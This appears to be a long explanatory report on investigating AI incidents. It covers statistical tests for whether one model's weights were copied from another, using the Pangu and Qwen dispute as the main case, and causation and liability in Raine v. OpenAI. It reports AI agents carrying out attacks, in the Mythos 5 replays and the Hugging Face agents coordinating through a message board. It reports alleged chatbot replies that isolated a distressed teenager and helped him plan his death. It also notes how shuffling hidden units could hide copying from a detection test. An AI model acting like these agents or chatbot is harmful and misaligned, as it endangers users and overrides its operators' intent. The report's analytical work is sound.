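The most direct way to get a null distribution would be to train hundreds of models from scratch on Huawei's recipe and compare each with Qwen, but that would be far too expensive. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) introduces a way to get the equivalent of many independent models from one.

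They use the fact that the order of units inside a network is arbitrary. Each layer contains a block with thousands of hidden units, and each unit has its own incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping two units along with all their weights doesn't change the model's output. Before training, the developer sets the weights at random, so every order of the units is equally likely. The usual training methods treat all units alike, so if the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. A reordered copy is therefore as likely to have come out of training as the model itself.

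The test then compares the model and its reordered copies with a second model. If the developers trained the two models independently, the order of their units is unrelated, and the real model should be no more similar to the second than its reordered copies are. If someone fine-tuned one from the other, unit 37 in the fine-tuned model still resembles unit 37 in the model it came from, and reordering destroys that resemblance.

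Suppose one model has three units with weights of 1, 4 and 9, and another has three with weights of 1.2, 3.9 and 8.8. The squared differences add up to 0.09. The first model's units can be put in six orders, and the next best order, 4, 1, 9, gives 16.29. If the models were independent, each order would be equally likely to be the real one, so the chance that the real order would match best is 1/6. This is weak evidence only because three units have so few possible orders, whereas seven units would have 5,040.

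A real layer has far too many orders to try them all, so the analyst draws T of them at random and computes

p = (1 + number of reordered copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1).

If none of 999 reordered copies reaches the observed similarity, p = 1/1,000. If 49 do, p = 50/1,000, or 0.05. The p-value is exact because, if the two models are independent, the original is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 models (itself and its 999 copies), with ties broken at random. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it holds even if both developers used the same training data.

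Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models that share the design of Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. With 99 reorderings, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. In the comparisons with Llama 2 that they list, every derived model had this value, while independent models had values such as 0.26 and 0.98. A faster version compares the order of the units directly and can give lower p-values. For all 69 related pairs, its p-values were too small for the computer to represent, even when developers had trained one of the models on another 750 billion tokens.

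They also ran a control that the Pangu dispute lacked, training two models on the same data with the same method and changing only the random starting weights and the data order. At four points in training, the exact tests gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.93, so similar training alone did not produce a significant result.

This null distribution can't be used for HonestAGI's measure. Reordering the entries of a matrix leaves their standard deviation unchanged, so every reordered copy would tie with the original. The same property makes the measure hard to evade. If someone fine-tunes a model and then shuffles its hidden units, the shuffling doesn't change the standard deviations, but it makes the exact test give an unremarkable p-value. A low p-value from the exact test is therefore strong evidence against independence, but a high one may only mean that someone shuffled the units to hide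 the copying.

#### Tests that could reach Pangu

The exact test also needs two models of the same design, and Pangu and Qwen have different designs. Zhu and colleagues offer a second test for such pairs. The blocks it examines have two matrices, called gate and up, whose outputs the model multiplies unit by unit, so anyone who shuffles one must shuffle the other in the same way. The test matches the units of the two models twice, once by their gate outputs and once by their up outputs, and measures how well the two matchings agree. For the 141 independent pairs among the 21 models, the results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. For the related pairs, they were close to zero. Nobody has proved that this must hold for other models. Pangu and Qwen both have gate and up matrices, so an analyst could apply the test to each of Pangu's experts.

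Zhang and Goldstein get a p-value from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token. They compute the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's. For independent models it should be a random rotation, while for a parent and child it should be close to no rotation at all, apart from a possible reordering. With embeddings of d numbers, and a score t that reaches d when the match is perfect, they estimate

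p = d! × exp(−t² / 2).

The factor d! corrects for searching every possible reordering. When d is 1,000, t must exceed about 109 before p falls below 1, but when t is 120, p is already around 10⁻⁵⁵⁹. The method can compare models with different vocabularies, such as Pangu and Qwen, by using the tokens they share. If a developer had replaced the embeddings entirely, however, they would contain no evidence of copying.

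Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that runs four kinds of weight comparison and prints each score beside the scores of unrelated models. They consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, so the tool names a parent model only when the estimated probability is at least 90%. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models and bases they did not come from, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-match rate extends to about 3.4%.

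Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers while the Pangu dispute was in the news. The dispute remains unsettled. Shao and colleagues write only that Pangu "may have been developed" from Qwen, and Alibaba had not commented when TMTPOST reported on the case. In September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026), Huawei published the training code for a later Pangu model, but that code can't show where the 2025 model's weights came from. Saved copies of the 2025 model from the first days of its training would be much better evidence. If they showed that its weights began as random numbers and changed step by step into the released version, Huawei's account would be hard to dispute.

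On the evidence so far, derivation from Qwen is a serious possibility, and the reported 0.927 does not prove it.

### Whether a service still runs the same model

Permutation tests can also help an investigator who doesn't have the model's weights. Replaying an incident is informative only if the replay uses the version of the model involved in the incident, which the provider may have since replaced. Model equality testing checks whether two sources of text are the same model.

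Suppose someone saved 100 answers to a fixed question in the week of the incident, and an investigator collects 100 more today. "Blue" is the answer 60 times in the old set and 40 times in the new one. If the model has not changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the investigator can shuffle them among the 200 answers and recompute the gap between the two "blue" counts. In 999 shuffles, a gap of 20 or more in either direction will occur about seven times, which gives a p-value of (1 + 7)/1,000, or 0.008. This also works for long answers if the investigator can measure how much two sets of texts differ.

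An investigator needs either old answers for comparison or released weights from which to run a reference copy. The comparison also has to allow for ordinary variation. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from their one-word answers, retested fourteen models weeks to three months after the original runs. Their favourite answers matched on 89% of the questions. Two halves of a single day's samples matched on only 84%, partly because each half contained fewer answers. If a service now gave a different favourite answer to one question in ten, an investigator would therefore have no reason to think that anyone had changed the model.

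A service's answers can also change while its model stays the same, for example if the provider adds hidden instructions. *Forty Questions* found that the company Writer bills 243 input tokens for a one-line question to its model Palmyra X5, which suggests that Writer adds its own text. So a low p-value means that something in the service has changed, but not necessarily the weights.

A high p-value also does not rule out a change that affects only a few prompts. If an update affected 1% of possible prompts and the investigator tested 20 chosen at random, there would be an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none of the 20 was affected. The behaviour that led to an incident is often rare, so the prompts should include some that resemble the incident.

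### Whether a model trained on a given text

Copyright claims and suspicions of cheating on benchmarks raise the related question of whether a developer trained its model on a particular text. Yonatan Oren and colleagues devised a test for files of separate items whose order is arbitrary, such as 500 exam questions. A model that trained on such a file may have partly memorised the sequence and give the published order a higher probability than other orders. The analyst computes the probability of the file in its published order and in 999 shuffled orders. If the model never saw the file, the published order is no more likely than any other to have the highest probability. If it does have the highest, p is again 1/1,000.

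Familiar question topics can't cause a false alarm, because they raise the probability of every order equally. The test fails if the original order wasn't arbitrary, for example because the easy questions came first. It also misses a file whose items the developer shuffled before training, and it doesn't work for a novel or a news article, whose paragraphs have only one sensible order.

For texts like those, researchers have tried membership inference, which usually means checking whether the model predicts the text suspiciously well. Jie Zhang and colleagues argue that such attempts usually have no valid null distribution. To get one, the analyst would have to retrain the model without the text and measure how well it then predicts the text. Analysts have instead compared suspect texts with ones published after the model's training ended. But newer articles mention newer people and events,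 which makes them harder to predict whether or not the model trained on the older ones. Publication date is therefore a confounder, and even a tiny p-value could reflect the difference in dates rather than training on the suspect texts.

An author can set up a valid test before publishing her text. She writes down 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random and hides it in the text. If a model later predicts that string better than any of the other 999, the p-value is 1/1,000, because each string was equally likely to be picked.

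Something like this happened by accident in 2024, when Stanford students presented a model called Llama3-V. Zhang and Goldstein describe how critics showed it ancient Chinese inscriptions on oracle bones, which few models can read, and asked for the modern characters. An existing Chinese model, MiniCPM, had learned to read them. Llama3-V could read them too, which helped to show that the students had copied MiniCPM. Nothing was chosen at random, so there is no exact p-value, but an independent model would have been very unlikely to have that skill.

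### Who copied, by what route, and with what result

However small, a p-value from Zhu and colleagues' test can rule out only independent training. It would be just as small if Huawei had started from Qwen, if Alibaba had started from Pangu, or if both had started from a third model. Alibaba published Qwen 2.5 in 2024, which makes it implausible that Alibaba started from Pangu, but the dates can't rule out a third model.

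The tests can sometimes narrow down how one model was derived from another. Zhu and colleagues compared two models of different design, StripedHyena and Mistral 7B, one matrix at a time, and found that the embeddings and some of the attention matrices were probably shared. But weight tests can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an old one, because the new model starts from its own random weights. Distillation is also hard to detect from outputs. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the answers of DeepSeek-V3 with those of 13 other models, some of which had learned from DeepSeek's output. The closest match in that group gave the same first word as DeepSeek-V3 85% of the time, while two Qwen models outside the group did so 86% of the time. A permutation test that shuffled the labels of the 13 models gave a p-value of 0.13. Models that learn from similar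 data can give similar answers without any copying.

Weights contain no record of who did the work or what they knew. Yoon and colleagues wrote that the main contributors to Pangu were "probably aware of their misconduct", a claim that no correlation could support. HonestAGI also reported messages from people who claimed to work on the Pangu team and said the accusation was true, but it could not verify who they were. Investigators could look for evidence in download logs, internal emails and training records. Building on another model is not necessarily wrong, since many open licences allow it if the developer gives credit. Huawei was accused of concealing its model's origin.

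Evidence that a model was copied does not by itself explain a harm the model causes. Suppose that a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and a test shows that its developer built it from another company's model. An investigator could ask the parent model the same question many times. If the parent never makes the mistake, the later training or the chatbot's instructions are the likelier source. If the parent makes it just as often, the chatbot may well have inherited it. But a model that the developer had trained from scratch might have learned the same wrong dose from the same websites and given the patient the same advice.

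## Chat logs as evidence in a death: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. His parents found the conversations on his devices after his death. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court, arguing that defects in ChatGPT and OpenAI's negligence caused their son's death. OpenAI denies this.

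The suit is still pending. In February 2026 a judge coordinated it with eleven similar cases under a single judge and paused them all until that judge took over. The Raines had opposed this and OpenAI had supported it, according to Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) counted about two dozen suits in July and reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides also dispute whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules of product liability.

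### What each side counts

Both sides rely on counts from the same conversations. The family's figures come from the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the parents' lawyers, Edelson PC. OpenAI's figure comes from its November 2025 court reply, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

| Count | Party that reports it |
|---|---|
| Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times | The family |
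| OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with a score above 50% and 23 above 90% | The family |
| Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025 | The family |
| ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times | OpenAI |

All of these counts could be accurate. They may overlap, because a reply that recommends a suicide prevention line also mentions suicide. If 100 such replies each used the word twice, they would account for 200 of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions, and more than 1,000 would come from other replies. Chatbots also tend to write more than their users, so a ratio of six to one does not show who kept raising the subject. To find out, someone would have to read each conversation and mark who brought it up first.

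The counts also give every message equal weight. The family's lawyers quote replies that they say discouraged Adam from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. One such reply at a critical moment could matter more than a hundred referrals to a helpline. OpenAI says the lawyers selected passages that need more context. It filed the full transcripts under seal, according to LexisNexis, so outsiders can't check either side's figures.

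OpenAI's total also doesn't show when ChatGPT pointed Adam to help. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Suppose ChatGPT gave 100 referrals in response to the 377 flagged messages. It might have given them at a steady rate of 27%, or it might have given 50 in response to the first 60 flagged messages (83%) and 50 in response to the other 317 (16%). The second pattern would be the kind of decline that OpenAI described. The dated transcripts would show which pattern is closer to what happened.

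The weekly rise in flagged messages should also be compared with the rise in total use. According to Edelson PC, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, while messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If "a few dozen" means about 30, both grew by about the same factor, and the share of messages about self-harm stayed about the same. The tenfold increase is still a serious warning sign, but it does not show that the conversations became more focused on self-harm as well as more frequent.

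The lawyers link the increase to a change in OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. They allege that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from the document's list of prohibited content and instead told the models to take extra care. Their argument rests on a before-and-after comparison of one person, whose distress may have been growing anyway. They also date some of the harmful replies to January, before the change. ChatGPT's behaviour may also have changed on a different date from the document. Comparing many users before and after the change would be more informative, but only OpenAI has the data.

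#### What OpenAI's systems registered

The flags matter mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew or could have known. The lawyers allege that its systems scored Adam's messages in real time. But the same figures were in the original complaint, which Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes, and the family filed it before they could demand OpenAI's internal records through the court. Those records would show what the company detected at the time, whereas the scores show only what it could have detected if the lawyers produced them by running the saved messages through OpenAI's public moderation tool.

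The scores are hard to interpret. Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50% or less. If the scores are true probabilities, more than half of the flagged messages were no more likely than not to involve self-harm. The lawyers report that the last photograph Adam sent, shortly before his death, scored 0%, although they consider it plain evidence of danger. They cite OpenAI's claim that the tool is up to 99.8% accurate, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool detects a rare kind of message. If 0.2% of messages concerned self-harm, a tool that never flagged anything would also be 99.8% accurate.

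Safety tests provide evidence about the model in general. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, with single questions, it correctly identified requests for self-harm instructions 100% of the time, compared with 73.5% in tests that used longer conversations. The lawyers attribute the difference to conversation length, but if the longer tests also used harder questions, length would explain only part of it.

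A log like this can establish what Adam and ChatGPT wrote and in what order. The log from the Tempe crash covered every step from the first detection to the impact, but this one lacks the step from ChatGPT's words to Adam's death, which took place in his mind. Researchers could replay the conversations with a stricter version of ChatGPT and measure how its replies change, but they could not determine how Adam would have responded to those replies.

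### General and specific causation

American courts, especially in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, often separate general causation, which is whether something can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it caused the harm in the case at hand. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims against chatbot companies will be decided on causation and will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

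The distinction helps explain both the appeal and the limits of handling the cases together. In the petition that led to the Superior Court of California's order, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs claimed that chatbots can cause psychosis and that questions common to all the cases outweighed the differences. Evidence about whether ChatGPT can cause this kind of harm would be useful in every case, though another family would get little help from evidence about whether it harmed Adam Raine.

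The number of suits is not good evidence of general causation. According to the petition, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 63,000 of those users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Dozens or even thousands of deaths among users are therefore compatible with a harmful effect, a protective effect, or no effect. To distinguish these, researchers would need to know how many deaths would have occurred without ChatGPT.

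#### "But for" and "substantial factor"

The usual legal test of specific causation is the "but for" test. To meet it in a civil case, the plaintiff must show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. California juries instead decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard jury instruction describes this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause.

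Under the second test, the judge in most cases also tells the jury that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The main exception is for separate causes that would each have been enough alone, such as two fires that merge and destroy a house. A California family will therefore usually have to address whether the death would have happened anyway, too.

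OpenAI's defence addresses that question. The company told the court that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. It also said that in his last weeks he had told ChatGPT of repeatedly reaching out to people, including some he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). If true, these claims make it more plausible that he would have died anyway. They do not settle the question, because someone already at risk may also be more easily affected by a chatbot's replies, and the law generally holds defendants responsible for harm to unusually vulnerable people.

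For the design claims, the question is whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had lacked the alleged defect, not whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had never existed. The family says, for example, that ChatGPT should have ended conversations about suicide. A stricter chatbot might have led him to ask a person for help, or to use another website.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court made an exception where a defendant intended to cause serious mental distress and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A negligent defendant would be liable only if the victim could not control the impulse to commit suicide. In October 2025, the Raines amended their suit to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which TIME reported could increase the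 damages. The change might also affect how a court treats causation, although intending to keep users engaged is different from intending to distress them.

### When a doubled risk becomes a probable cause

Courts have sometimes used statistics about groups to infer what caused one person's injury. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied California law to claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. Such defects also occur without the drug, and nothing about an affected child shows what caused the defect. The court held that the families' statistics had to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk.

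The reasoning starts from the relative risk, RR, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among comparable people who were not exposed. If the unexposed risk is r, the exposed risk is RR × r, and the excess is RR × r − r. Dividing the excess by the exposed risk gives

excess share among exposed cases = (RR × r − r) / (RR × r) = 1 − 1/RR.

If 10 people in 100,000 suffer a harm without the exposure and 20 in 100,000 suffer it with the exposure, the relative risk (RR) is 2, and 50% of the cases among exposed people are in excess of the number expected without the exposure. This share is 33% at an RR of 1.5 and 67% at an RR of 3. When the RR is above 2, more than half of the exposed cases are excess cases. The argument is that the exposure then more likely than not caused the plaintiff's harm, if nothing distinguishes the plaintiff from the other exposed cases.

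The formula works only if the relative risk measures an effect. Suppose that heavy chatbot use has no effect on suicide, but that 20% of heavy users are in severe distress, compared with 5% of other people. If the yearly risk is 100 in 100,000 for people in severe distress and 5 in 100,000 for people who are not, the average risk is 24 in 100,000 for heavy users and 9.75 in 100,000 for other people, a relative risk of about 2.5. The formula would attribute 59% of the heavy users' deaths to the chatbot, although it caused none of them.

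The relative risk also has to apply to the individual. An average of 1.2 across all users could combine no effect on most people with a large effect on a few who are already suicidal. A court considering Adam's death would need a figure for teenagers with a similar history and pattern of use, but the more closely the group matches him, the fewer people it includes.

Even a sound relative risk can understate the share of cases that an exposure caused. Suppose that 10 people in 100,000 would die without a chatbot, and that the chatbot prevents 5 of those deaths but causes 15 others. There are then 20 deaths, so the relative risk is 2 and the formula gives 50%. But the chatbot caused 15 of the 20 deaths, or 75%. A chatbot could have both effects if it refers some users to help and encourages others to harm themselves.

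In a related objection, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued in 1999 that the excess share can entirely miss cases in which an exposure brings forward a harm that would have happened later anyway. The excess share is therefore at best a lower limit on the probability of necessity, and a relative risk below 2 does not show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. The court in the Bendectin case accepted that a plaintiff could combine a relative risk below 2 with other evidence about the individual.

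A strict threshold also has odd results. If the relative risk rose from 1.9 to 2.1, the share of exposed cases that are excess cases would rise only from 47% to 52%, but the number of families who would win on statistics alone would go from none to all.

#### Why there is no figure for chatbots

Nobody appears to have published a relative risk of suicide for chatbot users that a court could use. Such a study would have to be very large because suicide is rare. If 10 in 100,000 teenagers die by suicide in a year, researchers would have to follow about 235,000 users and 235,000 comparable non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that risk at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to measure how distressed the teenagers were before they started using a chatbot.

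OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing signs of suicidal thoughts or plans. The estimate covers conversations, not deaths. Because it has no comparison group, it can't show whether ChatGPT makes such thoughts more common or whether users are telling it about thoughts they would have had anyway. It is still useful for deciding how much effort to put into safeguards.

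The Raines object to particular features of ChatGPT, so comparing people who use it with and without those features would fit their claim better than comparing users with non-users. Companies often test changes on randomly chosen users, which removes confounding. If OpenAI tested its safeguards this way, its records could show how each version affected later signs of crisis. Deaths would still be hard to study, since a company rarely learns that a user has died.

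Even without a relative risk, the Raines can rely on the content of the conversations, testimony from people who knew Adam, and psychologists' opinions. The doubling argument is most useful when a harm has no visible connection to its suspected cause, but the Raines have months of messages in which their son discussed his intentions with ChatGPT.

### What an expert may tell the jury

Before a jury hears an expert's opinion on causation, a judge decides whether it is reliable enough. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs this decision. Since an amendment in December 2023, it has stated explicitly that the party offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that

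- the expert's knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The Daubert questions about testing, error rates, peer review and general acceptance help judges assess an expert's method. They come from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in an earlier stage of the Bendectin litigation. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert who moved directly from GPT-4o's 73.5% score to the cause of one death would leave such a gap.

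The Raines sued in a California state court, which is not bound by these federal rules but applies similar ones. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude expert opinions that are speculative or rest on material that does not support them. For new scientific techniques, California also requires general acceptance among the relevant scientists. A count of the word "suicide" would probably raise few problems under either system, since OpenAI can repeat it. Another figure in the complaint, that 67% of Adam's conversations had mental health themes, came from a classifier and is open to more questions, starting with how often the classifier is wrong.

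Specific causation is harder to present. Experts in injury cases often list the possible causes and rule them out until one remains. This method requires evidence that each listed cause can produce the harm, so it can't replace proof of general causation. It also works poorly for suicide, because several causes usually contribute and finding one doesn't exclude the others.

#### A proposed rule for machine-generated evidence

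Rule 702 concerns witnesses, so it does not cover a program's output when a party offers it without an expert to explain it. The proposed Federal Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such machine-generated evidence if the evidence would have to meet them when presented by a human expert. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

The federal judiciary's rules committee published the draft in August 2025 and accepted comments until 16 February 2026. The Justice Department's representative had voted against it at an earlier stage. The rule could not take effect before December 2027, even if the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court approved it and Congress did not object.

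Such a rule might apply to OpenAI's moderation scores. If a family in federal court offered the 377 flags as proof that a user was in danger, the judge would have to consider how reliable the classifier was. If the family offered them only to show that OpenAI had received a warning, the accuracy of each flag would matter much less, because a company can notice or ignore even a mistaken alarm. For that purpose, the family would need proof that the system had produced the flags at the time.

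### The EU's presumptions

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes causation easier to prove in some cases. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial change made through a software update counts as a new release.

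The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, so a European company could not rely on OpenAI's argument about services in quite the same way. It also covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. But its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so a company might argue that a chatbot's harmful reply is information. A claimant would answer that the defect lies in the system that produced the reply.

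Claimants who present enough evidence to make their claim plausible can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have broad powers to demand documents. The larger difference is in what a European court must presume:

| What the claimant has established | What the court presumes |
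|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

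The company can rebut each presumption. Suppose a European family proves that a chatbot's crisis safeguards failed in long conversations and that their child died by suicide after such a conversation. The family could argue that this kind of harm is to be expected from that defect, and a court that agreed would presume that the defect caused the death. The company might then point to earlier suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI has done, but it would have to persuade the court that the defect had not caused the death. It would need evidence of what the child would have done with a safer chatbot, the same evidence the Raines lack in California.

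## From how often to why: the cases compared

The seven investigations reached different kinds of conclusions. The table sets the best-supported finding in each case beside the main point that stayed unproved.

| Case | Evidence held | Method | Best-supported finding | Not proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Scores and arrest records, but no formula | Error rates and regression | Of defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants higher risk | That the formula treats defendants differently by race |
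| Rotterdam | The model and its training inputs, but no fraud labels | Changing inputs and rescoring | Recording people as female, young or weak in Dutch raised the average score | Whether those groups broke the rules more often |
| Tempe crash | A log of labels, predictions and plans, and the rules connecting them | Step-by-step reconstruction | The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it relabelled her, then held back its braking for a second | Why the labels kept changing |
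| Mythos 5 | A full transcript and the model | Replays from edited notes | Facts about real harm did not stop the attack in the replays, but a ban usually did | What started the attack, and whether biased reasoning drove it |
| Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model | Counts by AI classifiers | Agents spread the attack through a shared message board | How many would have attacked without the board |
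| Pangu and Qwen | Both models' weights | Correlations between weights | Copying is a serious possibility | That Huawei started from Qwen |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Saved conversations | Counts of words, flags and referrals | What Adam and ChatGPT wrote, and in what order | Whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had had better safeguards |

### Why some cases went further

What investigators could learn depended less on the amount of data than on whether they could change an input, whether they could run the same system again, and whether anyone had recorded the steps between input and outcome. ProPublica had records for thousands of defendants but could not tell how COMPAS used race, while Glenn Rodríguez learned a good deal about question 19 from one other inmate's reassessment.

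Changing an input controls for confounding. In Rotterdam, this test showed that parents scored high mostly because of their other characteristics. The Hugging Face investigators had no such test, so they could not separate the effect of the message board from that of the impossible tasks.

Investigators can often change the inputs even when they don't have the system involved in the incident. Anyone can give a public chatbot an edited prompt, but the provider may have updated the model since then. AISI could run Mythos 5 itself, whereas OpenAI had locked away the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

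The crash investigators in Tempe relied on recorded steps and knew the rule that connected each step to the next. An agent's transcript similarly records its commands and their results, but the agent's chain of thought is less reliable. A recorded step explains an outcome only if the later steps depended on it.

In the Raine case, the unrecorded step took place in Adam's mind and can't be repeated. In the Pangu dispute, the missing steps are the early states of the model's weights.

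### What rates imply about one case

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use a lawsuit to show why a question about one case is unusual. More than 3,000 women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. It could be established that each woman had taken the drug and had diabetes. The dispute was about whether the drug had caused the diabetes, which depends on what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe that.

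Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data can limit the answer. They studied the probability of necessity, the chance that a given harm would not have happened without its supposed cause. Suppose an experimenter assigns the supposed cause at random, and the rate of harm is p with it and q without it. Then

max(0, 1 − q/p) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p).

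To see where the two limits come from, suppose p is 60%, q is 30%, and there are 100 cases. Each case has one outcome if the cause is present and one if it is absent.

| | Harm without the cause | No harm without the cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with the cause | a | b | 60 |
| No harm with the cause | c | d | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The experiment gives the totals but not a, b, c and d, because each case is observed either with the cause or without it. The probability of necessity is b/60, the share of the 60 harmed cases that would have escaped harm without the cause. It can range from 50% to 100%. It is 50% if all 30 cases harmed without the cause are also harmed with it, which makes a and b both 30. It is 100% if the two groups do not overlap, which makes a 0 and b 60. The lower limit, 1 − q/p, is also the formula behind the courts' rule about a doubled risk.

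More runs would help the investigator estimate the limits of this range more accurately, but they would not narrow the range itself. With 100 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit would be about 30% to 64%, and with 10,000 runs it would be about 48% to 52%. Even then, the answer could lie anywhere between about 50% and 100%.

The range narrows to a single value if the harm always follows the cause. In AISI's replays from fully edited notes, Mythos 5 continued its attack in 25 of 25 runs without an explicit ban and in 3 of 25 with one. If the missing ban is the supposed cause, p is 100% and q is 12%, and both limits are 88%. So a ban would probably have stopped any given attack in the replays. With only 25 runs of each kind, the lower limit could be as low as about 64%. The figure also covers only replays from the edited notes, which differed from the original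 attack in several ways.

Applying an experiment's results to a particular case requires further assumptions. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, imagine that Ann's headache goes away after she takes aspirin. In a trial, 30% of people recover within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it, which implies a probability of at least 60% that aspirin caused the recovery of someone who took it. That limit applies to Ann only if she is comparable to the people in the trial and her decision to take aspirin reveals nothing more about how she would respond. The decision would reveal more if she took aspirin only when she felt really unwell. An investigator would face the same problem if a company gave its AI agent extra permissions only for the hardest tasks.

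#### What can narrow the range

If the cause never prevents the harm, c is 0 and the probability of necessity equals the lower limit. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. An experiment like the one above cannot confirm it, and it is often doubtful for AI systems. For example, a search tool can cause some harmful replies and prevent others.

Information about the type of case can help without that assumption. Suppose half of the 100 cases are long tasks, in which the harm rate is 80% with the cause and 0% without it. The rest are short tasks, with rates of 40% and 60%. The overall rates are still 60% and 30%. But if the incident happened in a long task, the cause was certainly necessary, because no long task ends in harm without it. If it happened in a short task, the probability that the cause was necessary could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even if the investigator does not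 know which kind of task it was, the lower limit rises from 50% to 67%.

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio showed in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) that a record of intermediate steps can also narrow the limits on the probability of causation, which even thousands of extra runs cannot do. Suppose a search tool can cause harm only by returning a misleading page, which it does in 80% of runs. Harm occurs in 67.5% of the runs with that page and 30% of the runs without it, so the overall rates are again 60% with the tool and 30% without. If the log shows that the tool did not return the page, the tool was not the cause. If the tool did return the page, the lower limit on the probability that it caused the harm is 1 − 0.30/0.675, or about 56%.

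Tian and Pearl found that combining an experiment with records of ordinary use can give tighter limits than either source alone. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to tighten these limits when researchers know only part of the causal structure. All these methods need information about how the system works or how people use it, which is harder to get than more runs.

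### When the system itself is random

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it usually picks one using pseudo-random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that in an agent, one different token can lead to a different tool call and then to a different course of events. So even if two runs have exactly the same input, one may end in harm and the other not, which limits what investigators can learn by sorting incidents into ever more similar groups.

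Suppose a model does harm in 60% of runs from a prompt, and in 30% if the operator adds a warning. It did harm in one run without the warning, and a court asks whether the warning would have prevented it. Dawid and Musio describe one model in which chance operates independently in the real run and the imagined run with the warning, so the probability that the warning would have prevented the harm is 1 − 0.30, or 70%.

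The same reasoning would give a 40% probability that adding a blank line instead would have prevented the harm, even if the blank line left the 60% rate unchanged. That 40% would reflect only the fresh random draws.

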